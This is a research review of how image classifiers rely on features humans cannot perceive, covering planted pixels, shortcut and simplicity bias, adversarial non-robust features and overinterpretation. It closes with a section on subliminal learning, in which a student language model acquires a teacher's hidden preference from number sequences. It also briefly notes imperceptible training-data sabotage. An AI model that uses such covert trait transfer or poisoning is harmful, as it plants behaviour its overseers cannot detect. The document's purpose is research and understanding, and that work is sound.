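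The networks may not have needed to learn about shape for this task. Malhotra and colleagues therefore planted pixels in three classes and left the other seven unchanged, so that the network had to learn about objects to classify most of the categories. It got nearly 90 per cent of the seven unchanged classes right. On the other three, it was almost perfect with the pixel and below chance without it. In another experiment, they first trained VGG-16 on ordinary images, to about 90 per cent accuracy, and then continued training with planted pixels. Its accuracy then fell to 0 with the wrong pixel and close to chance with no pixel, so it had lost its earlier ability to classify ordinary images.

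All these pixels were perfect or nearly perfect predictors. When only 90 per cent of the training images contained a planted pixel, VGG-16 classified about 70 per cent of images without one correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for a network trained without planted pixels. This gap narrowed as fewer training images contained the pixel, but a small gap remained at 70 per cent. A standard penalty on large weights, which engineers use to help networks generalise, made the problem worse.

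What did help was to replace the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters that respond to edges and bars, modelled on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. These filters largely blur away an isolated dot. The network then performed about equally well whatever pixel the test image had. The cost was high, since accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 fell from around 95 per cent to around 70. Malhotra and colleagues also acknowledge that a meaningless pattern wide enough to pass through the filters would probably work as well as the pixel had. Their fix excludes one kind of unintelligible feature by its size. (People seem to have stronger limits: Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, found that they overlooked many non-shape features even when these predicted the category better.)

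### Digits joined to cars and trucks

The pixel experiments, in which networks relied on an unintelligible feature over an intelligible one, don't show that networks favour unintelligible features in general. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave networks a choice between two features that anyone can name. Each picture was made of two images, one above the other. In one class, the images were a handwritten 0 from MNIST and a car from CIFAR-10. In the other, they were a handwritten 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

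To see which half of the picture a trained network used, they replaced one half of each test picture with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen picture. This breaks the link between that half and the label and leaves everything else in place. With random digits, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance for two classes. Accuracy did not change when they replaced the cars and trucks instead, so the networks had used only the digits.

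Shah and colleagues explained the result by simplicity, which they defined exactly. A feature's simplicity depends on the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For example, if a number is positive for class A and negative for class B, one cut at zero separates them, whereas a number that falls into five bands alternating between the classes needs four cuts. When both numbers predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the one that needed a single cut. They still did so when that number carried no information for a tenth of the examples, even though relying on it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy and relying on banded numbers could give 100. Here a bias towards simple rules lowers accuracy even on a held-out test.

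The joined-picture test is old, but networks still fail it. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), two networks scored 48.05 and 47.95 per cent when the digits were random, and 99.85 and 99.90 per cent when the vehicles were random. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) made the test harder by swapping the digits between the classes, and a four-layer network got nearly every picture wrong. Training with Muon, a recent procedure that gives more weight to less prominent directions in a network's updates, did not help.

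Yunis then showed that the same kind of network can use the vehicles if the digits become hard to use. The weights of a layer form a matrix, which linear algebra can break into directions ordered by strength. After training a network, he trained a new one from fresh weights and blocked it from using the three strongest directions in each layer of the first. He repeated this many times, blocking three more directions per layer each round. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were clearly detectors for 0 and 1. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles between the classes made the network misclassify more than 70 per cent of pictures. The method did not carry over to larger image networks, where groups of networks trained this way did about as well as groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

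Yunis points to the size of the updates to explain why a network would ignore a useful feature. With cross-entropy and two classes, each example pushes the network's output in proportion to the probability the network still gives to the wrong class. That probability is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the network has brought it down to 0.01 using the digits alone, the push is fifty times weaker, which leaves little to drive the learning of cars and trucks. The indifference argument concerned the lowest loss that a set of features allows. Here two features allow the same loss, but the one the network learns first removes most of the training signal for the other.

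### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one reason a network might learn a feature first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "availability" for everything that makes a network more likely to use a feature than statistics alone would predict. A more available feature is easier for the network to extract from its input. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability separately.

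Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers. One, z_c, is the core feature, and the other, z_s, is the potential shortcut. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around averages that have opposite signs in the two classes. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. For a predictivity of 0.9 the averages have to be about +1.28 and −1.28, and for 0.85 about +1.04 and −1.04. The network never sees these two numbers directly. Each one is multiplied by an amplification factor α and spread over 100 inputs along a random direction w, and the results are added:

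x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c.

A larger α amplifies a feature without making it more predictive of the label. Hermann and colleagues can also pass a feature through layers of random nonlinear functions, which they call nesting. A nested feature carries the same information, but a network has to undo the scrambling to use it.

Because the shortcut also predicts the label, a network can be right to use it. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They give both the same 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, spaced on an even grid, and score how closely their answers follow each feature's sign. The score, called reliance, is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.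 In most of their experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With those values and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

Many networks instead relied more on the louder feature when both had a predictivity of 0.9. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it predicted the label less well. This bias was larger in deeper networks. The same happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square at random positions, where the colours served as the two features. If the circle was larger, ResNet-18 tended to rely on its colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

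The bias nearly vanished in linear networks, which compute only weighted sums, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer brought it back. This is surprising because amplification speeds up learning in a linear network too. In a single weighted sum, a feature's influence grows at a rate proportional to the square of its amplification, so a feature amplified 64 times as much as another initially gains influence about 4,000 times as fast. The core feature can still catch up because relying on it more continues to lower the loss. Hermann and colleagues also analyze very wide two-layer networks mathematically. They find no availability bias in the linear case and a bias when the hidden layer is nonlinear, though their proof for the second case relies on approximations.

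Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks are not immune to shortcuts, however. They consider data that fall into clusters, most of which contain the shortcut, as in a collection of bird photographs where 95 per cent of waterbirds are in front of water. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the weight a linear network ends up giving to the direction of a cluster is

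π · m / (V + π · m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average spread within clusters. Take m = 1 and V = 0.25. A cluster with 45 per cent of the data then gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 5 per cent gets 0.17. If there were no spread, both would get 1.

The two results are compatible. Lim and colleagues derive their weights from the linear function that best fits the training data, which is the kind of reliance that Hermann and colleagues subtract before reporting a bias. A linear network trained on a lopsided collection uses the shortcut because it is useful there, whereas a nonlinear network may use it more than its usefulness warrants. Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on real photographs with known shortcuts and found that these predicted the labels less well than the core features but were more available.

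Availability is harder to measure than predictivity because it depends on the network as well as the feature. A weighted sum can detect the lone pixel in Wu and colleagues' images with hardly any calculation, because the pixel has an extreme colour at a fixed position. Judged by size, as the circle and the square were, it would be the least available feature possible. A horse may cover half the picture, but a network needs several layers to find it, as it does with the lit screen.

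### The cost of describing a rule

So far the theory explains which feature a network learns from a fixed collection of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the choice changes as the collection grows. They treat learning as a problem of sending a message. Suppose that two people both have the photographs and one of them wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting labels and then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. For a rule p and N examples, the expected length of the message is

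L(p) + N · E[−log₂ p(y | x)].

L(p) is the model cost, the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The other term is the data cost. It is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits instead of nats and added up over the examples. Some of it is unavoidable, because even the best rule may leave labels uncertain. Since that part is the same for every rule, only the excess matters in comparing them:

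L(p) + N · D(p).

Here D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible prediction. The model cost is paid once, while the excess data cost grows with every example. With few examples the cheapest message therefore uses a simple rule, even if it is often wrong, and with many examples it uses an accurate one, even if it is complicated. If rule 1 is simpler and rule 2 more accurate, the switch comes at

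N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. They coloured the digits red or green, and in some experiments they also added a "watermark", a pattern of 32 on-or-off pixels in the last column of the image. In one group of images, or environment, red went with the high digits and green with the low ones, and in the other the colours were reversed.

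In the first scenario there was no watermark, three quarters of the images came from one environment, and the shape of the digit always gave the right label. Colour alone therefore predicted the label 75 per cent of the time. Encoding the labels with a rule of that accuracy takes about 0.81 bits per label, while a perfect shape rule needs none. Suppose, for illustration, that the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule. Shape then gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. If colour were right 90 per cent of the time, it would need only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come after about 2,130 examples. More data therefore removes the advantage of the colour shortcut in this scenario, and does so sooner when the shortcut is less reliable.

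The second scenario used equal numbers of images from the two environments, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit matched the label only 85 per cent of the time. They then chose the colours using the flipped labels, so anyone who knew an image's environment could read its label exactly from its colour. The watermark revealed the environment, because each environment had its own list of 50 random patterns. The watermark did not predict the label by itself, but the watermark and colour together predicted it perfectly.

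A network has to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns to use the watermarks. The shape rule needs about 0.61 bits per label, so if the watermarks take 10,000 bits more to describe, they become worth learning after about 16,400 examples. Consistent with this, the trained networks relied more on shape as the data increased to an intermediate amount, then less as they began to use the watermarks. A network that had switched to the watermarks would do better on a held-out test but could fail on images from a new environment.

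In this case, more data led the network from a feature that people recognise to one that they don't. A person could see the column of pixels, but it would look like noise without the two lists. Together the scenarios suggest that a network may rely on shape, the sensible feature, only when the amount of data is between a lower and an upper limit. However, Marty and colleagues ran the scenarios as separate experiments and did not observe a single network going from colour to shape to watermark.

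To predict the switching points, the researchers measured each model cost by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, starting with a few examples and gradually adding more. At each stage they measured the network's loss on examples it had not yet seen. The model cost of a rule is the total loss in excess of the fully trained network's, so a rule that the network learns from few examples has a low model cost. The amounts of data at which trained networks actually switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amounts, across settings that varied the reliability of the features and the length of the watermark list.

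The prediction fits remarkably well, but Marty and colleagues based it on how quickly the same sort of network learned each feature separately. The result therefore shows that these speeds predict which feature a network will use when several are available. It does not explain why a network learns some features faster than others. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and they shifted gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The theory does not yet cover the many overlapping, partly predictive features in natural images.

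### When more data does not help

The description-length account assumes that training finds the rule with the shortest total description. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it always does. Paren controlled predictivity and availability using parity tasks. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among about half of them is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits matter. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive.

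Parity is easy to define, but a person shown thousands of such strings would probably not spot the rule. With 16-bit strings, both a simple layered network and a transformer, the design behind current language models, reached perfect accuracy after seeing about an eighth of the possible strings. The transformers handled noisy labels better, while the simple networks handled long strings better. Availability therefore depends on the type of network, and a feature that one network doesn't use may be easy for another to learn.

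For the transformers, more data could also make learning worse. With strings of 18 bits and 10,000 training steps, a transformer got 75.7 per cent of test strings right after training on 8,000 examples, but 50.1 per cent, no better than chance, after training on 80,000. It had not fitted its training data. With 100,000 steps, it learned the larger set perfectly. On strings of 22 bits, however, training accuracy was lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000, despite ten times as many steps.

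The description-length account concerns the best rule for a given amount of data, not the time needed to find it. So this doesn't refute the account, but it does limit what the account can predict about a real training run. The network may run out of steps before it learns an obscure feature, even if that feature would save more bits than it takes to describe. Unintelligible features are also not especially easy for networks to learn. The lone pixel is very available, but the watermarks take many bits to describe, and a long parity may be impossible to learn in practice.

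There is some evidence that availability outweighs predictivity in unaltered images too, not only in those with planted features. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue under a microscope, textiles and ground surfaces. They separated each image into components ranging from coarse, such as broad shading, to fine. Networks based most of their answers on a few coarse components. When Şirin and colleagues removed these from all the images and trained again, accuracy on ordinary held-out tests rose by up to 10 per cent. Removing information could only help because the networks had been underusing better features. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6 per cent.

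### How common are such features?

Planting a feature shows what a network will do if the feature is present, but not how often ordinary data contain such a feature. Malhotra and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have features like the pixel they planted, although they think it quite possible, since well-known collections are biased in other ways. The planted pixels were also unusually good cues. Wu and colleagues searched thousands of candidates for the most conspicuous pixel and put it in every image of a class, which doesn't happen in ordinary photographs. The experiment in which the pixel appeared in only some of the images is probably a better guide to natural conditions, and in that experiment the networks still learned a good deal about the objects.

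When Malhotra and colleagues gave a network fixed filters, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 25 percentage points. They infer that networks normally get much of their success from fine detail that people ignore. That may be right, but the filtered network also lost all colour and was restricted to edges and bars of a single scale, so several causes contributed to the drop. The result also doesn't show what the lost detail was. Researchers would have to identify that detail in ordinary photographs before they could remove it, whereas in a planting experiment they already know which feature to remove because they put it there.

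## Useful patterns in real data that people cannot see

Researchers can use a trained network to find features that nobody deliberately added to the data. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to make adversarial perturbations, which added faint patterns from one class of photograph to photographs of another. They then tested whether a new network could learn the classes from those patterns.

### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

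Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph x, they chose a target class t and searched the pictures x′ within a small distance ε of x for the one with the lowest loss L(x′, t), meaning the one the network most readily classified as t. With channel values scaled from 0 to 1, the squared changes could sum to at most 0.25. Spread evenly over the 3,072 channels, each change would be about 2.3 levels out of 255, so a cat perturbed towards "deer" still looked like the same cat.

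They then gave each perturbed photograph the label of its target class, so this cat was now labelled "deer". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. Finally, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on untouched photographs with their correct labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new network would have learned nothing about real deer. But it did learn to recognise many of the untouched photographs:

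| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 11 per cent on restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of animal.

The second and third rows differ in how Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets. With random targets, a cat is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "deer", so its visible features give almost no information about its label. With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "deer", every deer "dog", and so on. The visible features then predict the training labels very well but give the wrong answer on untouched photographs, so a network that relied only on them would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. To classify a real deer correctly,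 the network has to rely more on the faint pattern added to the cats than on the cats' visible features. The 43.7 per cent result is more impressive because fixed targets are the harder test.

Other researchers have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got lower scores. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports 46.8 and 21.9 per cent. All these scores are well above chance, so the effect is real, but its size evidently depends on the training and the perturbations.

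Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five other designs on the fixed-target photographs. The designs that learned most from them were the easiest to fool with perturbations computed for the original network. This fits the idea that different networks learn similar fragile features because the photographs contain those features.

The same trick could be used for sabotage. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that someone who could imperceptibly change every training photograph could teach a network to call cats birds while leaving all the labels correct. Because the labels are symmetric, the 43.7 per cent result implies that this would work on about 44 per cent of ordinary test photographs.

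### Could visible features explain the result?

With random targets, visible features may contribute a little. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the link between the feature and the label, but if the perturbation moves the feature in each picture towards the new label, the feature will average +0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in pictures labelled "dog". A network could learn from this small difference and apply what it learned to ordinary cats and dogs, where the difference is much larger.

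Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a classifier on only ten robust features, taken from a simple linear model. With random targets, it classified 23.5 per cent of untouched CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so visible features could account for part of the 63.3 per cent. Goh called this a weak lower bound on leakage, because more complicated robust features might leak more. With fixed targets, the same ten features gave 6.81 per cent, which is below chance. He found no sign of leakage in the fixed-target test and thought it plausible that fragile features produced most of the accuracy there.

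The fixed targets also help with the earlier problem of mixtures, such as cloudiness combined with fragile noise. A perturbation could reverse only the noise, while the robust part still indicated the original class. A network trained on the new labels would then learn the wrong association and fail on untouched photographs. Goh raises this problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) and agrees that the fixed-target experiment distinguishes such mixtures from features whose fragile part is itself useful.

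Goh also looked for features of the second kind in photographs of trucks and frogs. He considered only weighted sums of pixel channels, for which an adversary's effect is easy to calculate. If a is the list of weights, the feature's usefulness under attack is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ.

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second, ‖a‖\* measures how far an adversary can move the weighted sum per unit of permitted change, and ‖a‖_Σ measures how much the sum naturally varies between photographs. Goh split the photographs into a standard set of patterns, from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were more fragile and less useful, and no single pattern was both very useful and very fragile. But when he added many of the fragile patterns together with the right signs, he got a feature that was both. Real photographs therefore contain the same kind of faint, distributed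 signal as the earlier calculation with 1,000 channels.

A different objection is that the labels themselves pass on what the original network learned. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to relabel the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, without altering the images. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels still classified 49.7 per cent of the test photographs correctly. Wallace also had a network that recognised handwritten digits label pictures of clothes. A new network trained on those pictures and labels then recognised 91.04 per cent of handwritten digits.

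Wallace concludes that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another by training on its answers. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that a new network can learn something useful this way only if the original network's answers depend on useful features. For example, if the original network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network can learn from that mistake that green suggests a frog.

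This answers the objection, but the example also shows that a network can learn an intelligible feature from data that looks mislabelled, so wrong labels alone do not show that a feature is unintelligible. The evidence for invisible features comes from the fixed-target experiment, where a network that relied on the visible objects would give the wrong answers.

### Faults that belong to one network

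Not every adversarial perturbation uses a feature of the data. Nakkiran trained one network to be attacked and ten more of the same design from different starting weights. He searched for image changes that made the attacked network assign the target class while the other ten still assigned the original class. Changes of up to eight levels per channel succeeded on the attacked network 98.6 per cent of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary perturbations of the same size fooled a fresh network 52.1 per cent of the time.

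When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these special perturbations, the new network got only 2.5 per cent of untouched photographs right. It had learned the visible objects instead, and 75.9 per cent of the time it gave the label that the object had carried in training, such as "deer" for a cat. With ordinary perturbations of the same size, the network was right 23.7 per cent of the time and gave the object's training label 40.4 per cent of the time. With ordinary perturbations under a different limit on the size of the changes, the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 per cent. So networks do not always rely more on the faint pattern than on the visible object, even when the pattern is useful enough to learn.

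In another experiment, Nakkiran made pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and gave one in ten the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to these pictures. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a tiny perturbation. A network stopped after one pass through the data did not have this weakness. The pictures contained no useful fragile feature, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

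Engstrom and colleagues accept that such faults exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that repairing the faults would not be enough, because fragile features that do predict the label would still leave networks vulnerable.

Crawford and colleagues worked out a way to measure how much each kind of weakness contributes to an attack. They trained four more networks with the same design and procedure as the attacked one, but with different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' answers. For each successful perturbation, they measured how far this average answer moved between the original and the perturbed photograph. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and calculated

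score = (distance between the answers to the original and the perturbed photograph) / (average distance between the answers to ordinary photographs of the two classes).

A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affected the other networks, so it probably exploited a fault in the attacked network. A score of 1 means that it affected them as much as replacing the photograph with one from the target class would.

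For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the result depended strongly on how much the attacker could change:

| Largest change per channel | Accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 levels | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 levels | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 levels | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks thus relied mostly on faults, while the strongest relied almost entirely on features that the networks shared. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a fault often takes a smaller change than altering a feature of the data, and that attacks tend to alter features once they are strong enough.

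They checked the distinction by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the perturbed pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. Ordinary perturbations still produced the target class 95.1 per cent of the time, but with perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7 per cent of the pictures went back to their original class.

The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring perturbations at one level from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3 levels per channel, while adversarial training raised that average to about 13.

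The score is an imperfect measure of what is in the data. The four comparison networks had the same design as the attacked network, so they might share a weakness that comes from the design. Crawford and colleagues also expect some cases to fall between faults and features. A high score doesn't mean that people couldn't recognise the feature, either. Nakkiran suggests that a perturbation from "dog" to "plane" might make a picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The added blue could be too faint to see, but blue sky is an intelligible feature.

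### Adversarial training as a human preference

If fragile features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training photographs should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a "robustified" collection. They took a network made robust by adversarial training and recorded the values in its last layer before the output, which represent the features it uses to decide. For each training photograph, they changed the pixels of an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same values, then gave it the training photograph's label. Because they chose the unrelated photograph without regard to that label, only the features used by the robust network should predict the label in the new collection.

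Networks trained on this collection in the ordinary way did well on untouched photographs and had some resistance to perturbations. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another collection from an ordinary network. Its pictures mostly looked like the unrelated photographs they had started from, so their labels seemed wrong. Training on them still gave good accuracy, but almost no resistance. Crawford and colleagues' repetition of the experiment gives a sense of the sizes:

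| Training | Untouched photographs | Changes of up to 3 levels | Changes of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary training, robustified collection | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, control collection | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The data clearly affect robustness, since the last two rows differ only in the pictures. But the robustified collection gives much less protection than adversarial training, and almost none at eight levels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found that networks trained on such collections had little resistance to a stronger set of attacks.

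Crawford and colleagues suspected that these networks might have faults of their own, but only 9.6 per cent of the successful eight-level perturbations scored below 0.10, so most changed shared features. The researchers then used a network trained on the robustified collection to build another collection by the same procedure. Most of the new pictures looked like their unrelated starting photographs, as they do when the procedure begins with an ordinary network. The network had therefore learned fragile features even from pictures meant to contain only robust ones. Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, and that the data do not determine which of these a network will use.

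Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, meaning a preference about features that does not come from the data. They worked this out for two classes whose measurements are normally distributed. For example, one measurement might average +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a variance of 1 within each class, while a second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently within each class, they separate the classes equally well. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first and 10 for the second. A small change to the second measurement therefore has ten times as much effect on the classifier's output as the same change to the first.

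In their analysis, adversarial training replaces each variance s with

s/2 + c + √(c · s + s²/4),

where c grows with the size of the changes the adversary can make. If c is 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights about 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier now depends slightly more on the broad measurement, although the data have not changed. The narrow measurement loses weight only because people chose an adversary that can make equally large changes to both.

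This can make a network's features look more familiar, as in the robustified pictures. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that people will have to build their preferences into training. But a robust feature need not be a human concept, as the planted pixel showed.

### Whiskers or artefacts?

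Some fragile features may be small parts of things that people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguish fragile features that respond to artefacts of data collection from those that respond to details such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. Such a detail looks meaningless by itself, and a small perturbation can alter it, but it usually appears with a recognisable animal.

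To look for such details, Springer and colleagues trained networks on perturbed photographs with fixed targets, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class. They then tested the networks on robustified photographs, in which only robust features should be useful. If the networks had learned only artefacts unrelated to the visible animal, they should have scored below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 21.8 and 24.4 per cent on photographs robustified with adversarially trained networks, about twice the chance level of 11.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, they scored only 11.1 to 14.3 per cent, against a chance level of 10 per cent.

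The ImageNet scores are good evidence that some fragile features are entangled with recognisable ones, but the CIFAR-10 scores leave much of the networks' accuracy unexplained. The test also depends on the assumption that robustified photographs contain no useful fragile features. Crawford and colleagues later found that networks can learn fragile features from such photographs, which makes that assumption doubtful but supports the broader idea that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate.

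Li and colleagues doubt that fragile features are real, because they help mainly when a network is trained with labels. They took robust and non-robust collections made with label-trained networks and used them to train networks in three ways that do not need labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in a diffusion model, it removes noise. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network was trained on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary training with labels was 0.791 for the robust collection and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

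Adversarial perturbations likewise often fooled label-trained networks of other designs but seldom fooled networks trained by another method, even those of the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a kind of training.

Their results limit what the original experiment can establish. A learner that has to reconstruct whole pictures apparently gains little from these patterns, which fits the earlier point that a discriminator can ignore whatever doesn't help it predict the label. But calling the patterns unreal seems too strong, since they helped new networks classify unaltered photographs. Training without labels might also miss the patterns for a simpler reason. Each picture in the non-robust collection looks like an unrelated photograph with a faint pattern added, and without labels nothing directs the network to the pattern.

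### Fragments of ordinary photographs

The experiments so far all changed pixel values. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead left some pixels unchanged and blanked out the rest. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, remained. These were usually scattered across the picture.

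An 18-layer ResNet classified 95.17 per cent of the whole photographs correctly and 94.76 per cent of the fragments. On average, it was slightly more confident about the fragments. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the fragments got 19.2 per cent right, which is better than guessing, perhaps because a patch of blue suggests a ship, a bird or a plane. Carter and colleagues say a network overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They found signs of overinterpretation in an adversarially trained network too.

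On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average only about 9 per cent of a photograph's pixels to classify it with at least 90 per cent confidence. These pixels were often near the border, away from the object. Some of the examples make sense when seen with the whole picture. The fragment for "pizza" followed the edge of the plate and the table, and the fragment for "giant panda" included bamboo. In these cases the network was using the background, which people can easily name, even though the isolated pixels looked like nonsense.

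Carter and colleagues trained new networks on fragments alone to find out whether the fragments contained patterns that hold across the collection. The new 18-layer networks classified 94.96 per cent of the test fragments correctly. On ImageNet, where each fragment kept 10 per cent of the pixels, new networks reached 71.4 per cent, compared with about 77 per cent for a network trained and tested on whole photographs.

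These figures probably overstate how much information the pixels contain. Carter and colleagues used a trained network's prediction for each photograph to choose which pixels to keep, and that prediction was usually right. The choice of pixels could therefore reveal the class, much as the labels did in Wallace's experiment. For example, if the pixels kept for ships tended to be in certain places, a new network could learn to recognise ships from those places without using the pixels' colours.

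Consistent with this concern, accuracy fell to between 25.8 and 29.2 per cent when Carter and colleagues showed one network's fragments to other networks already trained on whole photographs. They interpret this to mean that a photograph contains many different sets of sufficient clues and that each network relies on its own. If so, the fragments partly reflect which clues one network uses.

A comparison with randomly chosen pixels avoids the problem. Networks trained on a random 5 per cent of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph classified about 51 per cent of similar test fragments correctly, five times the rate expected from guessing. A few scattered pixels therefore contain a good deal of information about the class. This doesn't show that people could never use that information, because the four participants had no training on fragments and did not see the random ones.

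### Preferences hidden in numbers

A related effect occurs in text. Engineers often train one language model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, in which a teacher instructed to love owls produced sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the remaining numbers. The student then also tended to prefer owls.

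The effect can go beyond a single word. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect occurred reliably in several OpenAI models and also in smaller models that anyone can download.

In early results, transfer worked mainly when the teacher and student began as the same model, which suggested that the signal depended on their common origin. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why this might be so. If the two start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a student that imitates any of the teacher's outputs also moves towards the teacher in other respects.

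Blank and colleagues identified a way this could happen. They compared a model's internal values with and without the instruction to love an animal. The average difference is a steering vector, which can be added to the internal values to change the model's behaviour. This vector makes the model favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers the model produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers can do so by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for the animal. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was producing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

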